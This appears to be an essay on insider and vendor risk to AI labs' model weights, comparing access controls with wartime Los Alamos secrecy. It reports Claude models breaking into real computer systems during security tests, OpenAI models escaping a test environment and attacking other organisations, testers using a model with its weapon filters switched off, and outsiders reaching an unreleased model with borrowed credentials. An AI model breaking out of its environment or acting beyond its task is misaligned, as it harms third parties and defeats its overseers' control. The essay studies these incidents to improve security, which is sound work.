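The public incidents involve smaller firms than Amazon or Microsoft. In June 2025, Business Insider reported that Scale AI, a data-labelling company, had kept confidential project material for Google, Meta and xAI in online documents that anyone with the link could open. That November, OpenAI disclosed that attackers had broken into Mixpanel, which analysed traffic on OpenAI's website for developers, and taken the names and email addresses of OpenAI customers. The attackers did not reach OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

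The closest case to a loss of a model came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and gave it to a small number of testers. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that members of a private online forum gained access the same day and used the model regularly afterwards, though not for hacking. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, along with details exposed in a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to train AI models. Fortune (2026) described the group as a handful of people in a private Discord chat. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor's environment.

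This is probably the access-key incident at data-labelling firms that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. The Next Web adds that Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and cut it off within 90 minutes. Anthropic deserves credit for the fast response, but its monitoring had not found the access in the preceding weeks.

A larger gap on the same platforms involved no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people who rated or tested Claude's answers for outside vendors could use it without the filters that block help with biological weapons. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people. Anthropic admits in its report that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of weapon-maker it worries about. Before April, such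 a person could probably have got a job as a tester.

Anthropic later used another model to search the saved conversations, and it flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests of the model's safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of the tests and found no clearly concerning misuse. At an illustrative rate of one hostile person in 10,000, a group of 50,000 would contain about five, so the result is reassuring but also somewhat lucky. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was open, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

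Evaluators can also cause harm unintentionally. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. An outside evaluator had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. In the IAEA's terms, the evaluator's staff would be unwitting insiders. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company's security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all".

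### Contracts and the provider's own controls

A lab's simplest remedy is to write conditions into its contracts. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to commit to running tests in a sealed environment with no internet connection by default. It also asked them to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed and to keep access keys outside it. Before testing, evaluators should have the model look for ways out under close supervision. During each test, they should use live monitoring that stops the test if the model goes beyond its task.

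These conditions deal well with mistakes. The published list doesn't mention vetting the evaluator's staff, so the conditions would have done little about a contractor who shares a password. Anthropic can enforce the conditions fairly easily, because most evaluators reach its models through an interface it can switch off. A host with its own copy of the weights is harder to discipline. Under Anthropic's policy, its Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, but the contracts are not public.

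Cloud providers also control their own staff's access to customer data, and some involve customers in those controls. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox asks the customer to approve a support engineer's request to see its data. Google offers a similar approval service, along with logs that show customers when its staff open their content. When the customer is an AI lab, these approvals are close to a two-person rule, with the lab as the second person.

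But these services cover only staff who use the official route, and the provider writes the log. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could watch a host's cameras or check that its entry records were complete. The same weakness affects several of the ten controls that rud.is lists from Anthropic's August report. For example, users of privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour, and the system rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations. Such controls should stop a thief who has taken over an Anthropic employee's account, but the provider's equipment probably enforces them. In its public report, Anthropic redacted caveats about six of the ten controls without saying which six.

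In 2024 Anthropic planned to plant decoys, including fake model weights, to detect intruders. A lab could place similar decoys on its cloud host's storage to catch a curious administrator, as long as the alarm goes to the lab and the host's staff can't tell which files are fake.

### Keys and encrypted computing

A lab can also encrypt its weights and keep the key on its own equipment. If it stops trusting the host, it can then refuse to release the key to new machines. But a machine that has already loaded the weights may keep them until it shuts down.

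Encrypted computing is meant to protect the weights at that stage. In a rented data centre, it matters who checks that each chip is running approved software. If the cloud provider does the checking, it is vouching for itself. If the lab does it instead, a dishonest administrator has to defeat the chip or find a flaw in the approved software.

Even with these measures, the lab has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the technicians who handle the hardware, so a small group of people could still steal weights from a host. That would be a large improvement over today, when anyone who can get administrator rights may be able to steal them.

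### One company responsible, or a licence for each

Technical measures reduce the number of people a lab has to trust, but they don't settle who is accountable if someone it still trusts steals something. Under a rule modelled on § 73.56, the lab would be accountable for every copy of its weights, wherever it was. A host could screen its own technicians, but the lab would approve each person who could touch the relevant machines and could withdraw that approval. A regulator would hold the lab responsible for a theft by a host's employee, even if that employee fell outside the lab's definition of an insider.

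Data-labelling is the easiest place to apply such a rule because the lab chooses the vendors, owns the interface and can cut off any account. Anthropic could require every vendor to meet a minimum screening standard and have its own staff approve each person before giving them an unfiltered model. Approving only the few who need unfiltered models would cost far less than approving all 50,000.

Cloud hosting is much harder. A technician in a shared data centre may look after machines for hundreds of customers, and the provider would not want every customer to approve its staff. The provider may also be many times larger than the lab and one of its main investors, as Amazon and Google are for Anthropic, so the lab has little power to insist on approval. Separate areas with dedicated staff would solve the problem of shared technicians. Providers already build these for governments, but they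 cost more and can't easily be added at every site that serves ordinary customers.

Nuclear regulators let a company transfer enriched uranium or plutonium only to someone authorized to hold it, and the company must check that authorization first. The recipient then has its own duties to the regulator. Under a similar rule for AI, each cloud provider would need a licence to hold advanced models and would have to meet a minimum standard for vetting, logging and physical security. A lab could send weights only to licensed providers.

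This rule would put the duty on the company that hires the technicians and controls the doors, which also has most of the useful information. It would also cover Google's customers who run Gemini on their own premises, if the models were capable enough. Its weakness is that two licence holders could blame each other for a theft, for example if a thief used a lab employee's password to copy weights from a host's machine. The law would have to hold both companies responsible for such a theft, or name one in advance.

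## What tighter access costs research, and the Los Alamos precedent

Licences for cloud providers would mostly burden the companies that host models, while limits on access for a lab's own researchers slow the people who improve the models. Current and former staff disagree about whether the protection is worth the slower work.

### The case for fewer people with access

RAND's advice to authorize fewer people rests on the assumptions that each person on the access list adds risk and that most of them could do their work without being able to copy the weights. Arithmetic supports the first assumption. The second is plausible for weights, since a researcher's code can run alongside the model without giving the researcher a copy. It is weaker when applied to ideas, because nobody knows in advance which other team's results will be useful.

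Former staff have also described loose access. According to the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, OpenAI employees were already warning executives and the board before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that outsiders, including foreign governments, could learn about the company's technology fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo about weak security after a hacker got into an internal discussion forum in 2023. He later said the memo was part of the reason the company dismissed him, which OpenAI denied.

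These accounts are good evidence that security was weak, but they don't show that narrower access was the best remedy. The people who warned about security had no way to measure how much a stricter system would have hindered research.

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, guessed in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024) that stopping the most capable state agencies might take about a third of an AI company's budget. He expected that governments would have to help, because a company that paid this alone would fall behind its rivals. His guess covers all security spending, of which access limits are probably a small part.

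### What speed is worth

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even against America's greatest adversaries. He was describing how the companies behave, not necessarily endorsing it.

The reasoning he describes has three steps: labs are close in capability, security slows them down, and falling behind is worse than a theft. The first is fairly safe to assume. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks American labs are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The other two steps depend on numbers that nobody has published, but a rough calculation shows how those two steps interact.

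Suppose a lab has a six-month lead over a foreign rival, and a theft would wipe it out. Access limits that slow research by 5 percent would set the lab back 0.6 months a year. They would be worthwhile if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by more than 0.6 ÷ 6, or 10 percentage points.

| Slowdown | Progress lost per year | Cut in yearly theft risk needed, 6-month lead | The same, 12-month lead |
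|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6 months | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 1.2 months | 20 points | 10 points |
| 33% | 4 months | 67 points | 33 points |

Modest limits on access look worthwhile if theft is a serious possibility. If security slowed research by a third, protecting a lab's lead would rarely be enough to justify it, although this calculation leaves out the harm a thief might do with a dangerous model.

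The calculation also includes only the foreign rival. A company is certain to lose the 0.6 months to every competitor, while a foreign theft may not help its American competitors at all. It can therefore act sensibly in its own interest and still spend too little on security. This explains DePue's observation without assuming that anyone is careless, and it supports a rule that binds all the labs at once.

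### Safety researchers who need the model itself

Some safety research requires direct access to a model. Checking a model for deception may require reading its internal signals, and measuring how easily its safeguards can be removed requires retraining it. If access limits stop this work, a lab may release a model with a flaw that researchers would have found.

Restricted tools can support most safety research, as they can other research, but safety researchers often need to run experiments that the toolmakers did not foresee. A lab that narrows access could let safety teams request exceptions and could publish how long it takes to answer them. Otherwise, a manager with a release date to meet could stall an inconvenient project by delaying its requests.

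Oversight can also increase the number of insiders. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic has brought in staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with "employee-like access" to its models. For its latest security exercise, OpenAI announced in November that researchers from the company Cathedral would use its models to look for weaknesses in its systems. Both measures are sensible, but they add insiders when RAND wants fewer.

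### People who notice something wrong

A third objection to tighter access concerns wrongdoing by the lab itself. Employees can report only what they can see, so a lab divided into sealed teams has fewer potential witnesses. Tighter access may also concentrate power, which would help a malicious chief executive. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could use them to seize control of a country.

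But the objection also depends on someone speaking up and someone with authority listening. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes two employees who emailed top executives about weak security months before OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked other organisations. Executives told them that testing had to move quickly to meet release dates.

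Wide access is a poor substitute for legal protection of whistleblowers and a board that reads the concerns staff send it. It may still be necessary, because people can't report a problem they never learn of. A lab could keep much of the benefit by sharing safety findings and incident reports widely while restricting training recipes, since an engineer can know that a model broke out of its test environment without knowing how it was trained.

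### Whether researchers would still come

Amodei (2026) offers limited evidence that good practices attract staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom came because of a particular responsible practice. He says he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates cite whatever practice they expect Anthropic to like, and so mislead other companies about what matters to recruits.

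Neither discusses access limits, which differ from most responsible practices because they put the recruit at a personal disadvantage. A researcher confined to one project learns less and has less to offer the next employer. Some will accept that at a lab whose caution they admire, but a lab that is the only one to adopt compartments will probably lose some people to a lab without them.

### Groves and Oppenheimer's bargain

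David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned this autumn and argued that labs should run like nuclear plants, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). A weapons laboratory is a closer comparison for deciding who may know what, because weapons scientists, like AI researchers, work on unsolved problems, while plant operators run a familiar machine from written procedures.

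The US Army opened its laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, in 1943 to design the first atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required, but J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, insisted that its scientists be able to talk to one another. Groves had originally planned to put the scientists in uniform, but he dropped the plan when many of those Oppenheimer was recruiting objected.

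The Department of Energy's official history *Scientists and Security* describes the rules Oppenheimer had settled by June 1943. Anyone could read a document if it would help them work better or keep secrets more easily. Group leaders could grant access to particular information, division leaders could grant it more generally, and the library kept a list of who had seen secret papers. Oppenheimer did not regulate conversation, but he urged people to think before they spoke.

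Oppenheimer also started a weekly colloquium on the laboratory's technical problems. Groves complained that it covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They agreed to admit scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details at the project's other sites, although Los Alamos needed that information.

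In return, the Army shut the scientists off from the outside world. It fenced the town and put a second fence around the technical area inside it. Censors read the mail. Meade (2003), the laboratory's archivist, adds in *History and Los Alamos* that employees could travel only once a month, and no more than 100 miles, and that counterintelligence officers eavesdropped in the hotels and bars of Santa Fe. Security inside was still imperfect, and night patrols confiscated about thirty unlocked documents a week.

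An AI lab can copy the open discussion Oppenheimer wanted at Los Alamos, but not the isolation Groves required in exchange. Its researchers live in San Francisco, have friends at rival labs and can resign to join those labs.

### What the spies could reach

Groves's half did not work either. For decades historians knew of three Soviet spies at wartime Los Alamos, and in 2019 Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified a fourth, Oscar Seborer. All four were passive insiders, as nuclear security uses the term.

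| Spy | Job at Los Alamos | What he passed on | Would a strict need-to-know rule have kept it from him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Theoretical physicist in the British team | Detailed bomb design, including implosion | Mostly not; he did implosion calculations |
| Theodore Hall | Young physicist on implosion experiments | Data on implosion that confirmed Fuchs's | Mostly not |
| David Greenglass | Army machinist who made moulds for the explosives | Rough sketches of parts | No; he handled the parts |
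| Oscar Seborer | Army technician | Unknown | Unknown |

Implosion, which squeezes a ball of plutonium with explosives until it detonates, was the laboratory's most valuable secret. At least three of the four spies needed to know part of it for their own work. The rule that kept technicians out of the colloquium presumably applied to Greenglass, but it did not stop his spying. Tighter compartments would have kept some of the surrounding detail from the Soviet Union, but probably not the central idea.

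Fuchs's case also shows how a shortage of skilled people can undo a restriction. Edward Teller declined to do the detailed implosion calculations, so Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, brought in members of the British team, including Fuchs. Groves had relied on British assurances that the team's members were trustworthy. An AI lab that relies on a partner's vetting likewise risks admitting someone the partner wrongly cleared.

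Compartmented sites also had spies. George Koval, a Soviet agent, worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, and later at Dayton, Ohio. Safety work gave him a reason to visit many parts of a site where other workers saw only their own areas. James Schoke, who trained people across the project to use radiation detectors, remembered having lunch with Koval and told the Nuclear Museum that he "never once suspected him to be a spy".

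Los Alamos is also a rare check on the illustrative rate of one hostile person in 1,000. If the laboratory employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people late in the war, its four known spies were between 1 in 500 and 1 in 1,000 of the staff. That rate is a minimum because other spies may remain undiscovered, as one of the four did for more than seventy years. The rate at a modern company could be quite different. Hall told himself that he was helping an ally, and few AI researchers could think that about a foreign intelligence service today.

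### What historians make of the trade

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949. A congressional committee concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviets at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a standard history, David Holloway put the gain at one to two years and thought that uranium supply did more to determine the pace. At his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer called Fuchs's leak by far the gravest known (transcript in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002).

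The gain from openness is harder to date. In the summer of 1944 the laboratory learned that its simpler bomb design would not work with plutonium. Oppenheimer reorganised much of the staff around implosion within weeks, and they tested a bomb the following July. *Critical Assembly* (1993), a technical history by Lillian Hoddeson and co-authors, stresses how closely the laboratory's physicists, chemists and engineers worked together. Staff who already knew about one another's problems could probably change direction faster. But no comparable laboratory did the same work under Groves's rules, so any estimate of the time saved is a guess.

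Openness also covered only a small part of the project. Los Alamos accounted for about 4 percent of the cost, and most of the rest went to factories where workers knew very little about the project. Goldberg's *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. He could make an exception for the people who had to invent something and still keep most of the project closed. The same exception at an AI lab would leave less closed, because a much larger share of its staff does research.

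Groves's rules caused problems at the factories too. By Richard Feynman's account, Los Alamos discovered that workers at Oak Ridge were storing enriched uranium in quantities that could have started a chain reaction, because nobody had told them what the material was for. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain, and told him to say that Los Alamos could not take responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff knew how the material behaved. This is the strongest historical argument against AI labs cutting off safety researchers' access, because the people at risk did not know enough to ask for the information they lacked.

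### Weapons laboratories today

Secrecy at Los Alamos loosened after the war. Meade writes that Norris Bradbury, Oppenheimer's successor, encouraged staff to publish their basic research and join professional societies, and that some graduate students used data from their secret wartime work in their theses. A panel of scientists began deciding which records the government could safely release.

At Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three American weapons laboratories, a designer now needs both a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's highest ordinary level, and a work reason to see a particular design. Classified work stays in guarded areas and on separate networks. The laboratories also do a great deal of unclassified science nearby, where foreign researchers can work, and they review papers before publication. They set aside several percent of their budgets for projects their own scientists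 propose.

Under this approach, Renata, the researcher from Brazil, would work on open problems without access to weapon designs. An AI lab could treat new hires the same way, giving them model weights or the best training recipes only once it knew more about them.

Badly chosen security has also harmed the weapons laboratories. In 1999 the government accused Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American at Los Alamos, of mishandling weapons data, after suspecting him of spying for China. He spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before pleading guilty to one count. The judge apologised for his treatment, and Asian American groups called on scientists to boycott the laboratories. In 2002 a commission led by John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary, warned that the Energy Department's security practices put both its science and its security at risk.

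Then in July 2004 Los Alamos reported two classified disks missing, and its director halted nearly all work. Some of it did not resume for months. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created inventory labels for them. The GAO reported cost estimates ranging from about $120 million to $370 million. Keeping accurate records would have cost far less than the broad restrictions imposed in a panic.

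Weapons laboratories can tolerate more delay than AI labs. Many of the designs they protect are decades old and still dangerous, while a training method may be out of date within a year. They also don't have competitors that can quickly hire away their staff. Their slow pace would suit AI labs less well than their practice of closely guarding a defined set of secrets and leaving the surrounding research fairly open.

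### What labs have paid so far

The recent figures measure the resources spent on security in general, not how much narrower access hinders research. Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI executive, moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August and now leads the effort to secure its internal systems, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI has not published how much product work the reassignment delayed.

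The effect on Anthropic's research is more visible. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from model development to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Part of the security work is replacing outside software with Anthropic's own code, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. Deutscher adds that OpenAI says it has taken a similar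 step with its next flagship model.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", but *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a much smaller effect on the technology. Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, modelled the delay as pushing back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, or about 6 percent of the 42 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei expects smaller-scale research, which continues during the delay, to make up some of the lost time, though far from all.

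The two judgments are compatible because a company can lose six weeks of a product's life while the methods behind the product keep improving. If the forecasters are right, a pause for security slows AI progress very little, which weakens the argument that labs can't risk one. Narrower access might slow progress more, since it would hinder the everyday research that continued through this pause. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, although a single day's trading can't show why.

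No lab has published a measurement of how much access limits alone slow research. A lab could measure this fairly easily by moving its research teams onto restricted tools in random order over several months and comparing how long the same kinds of experiment take for teams that have and haven't moved.
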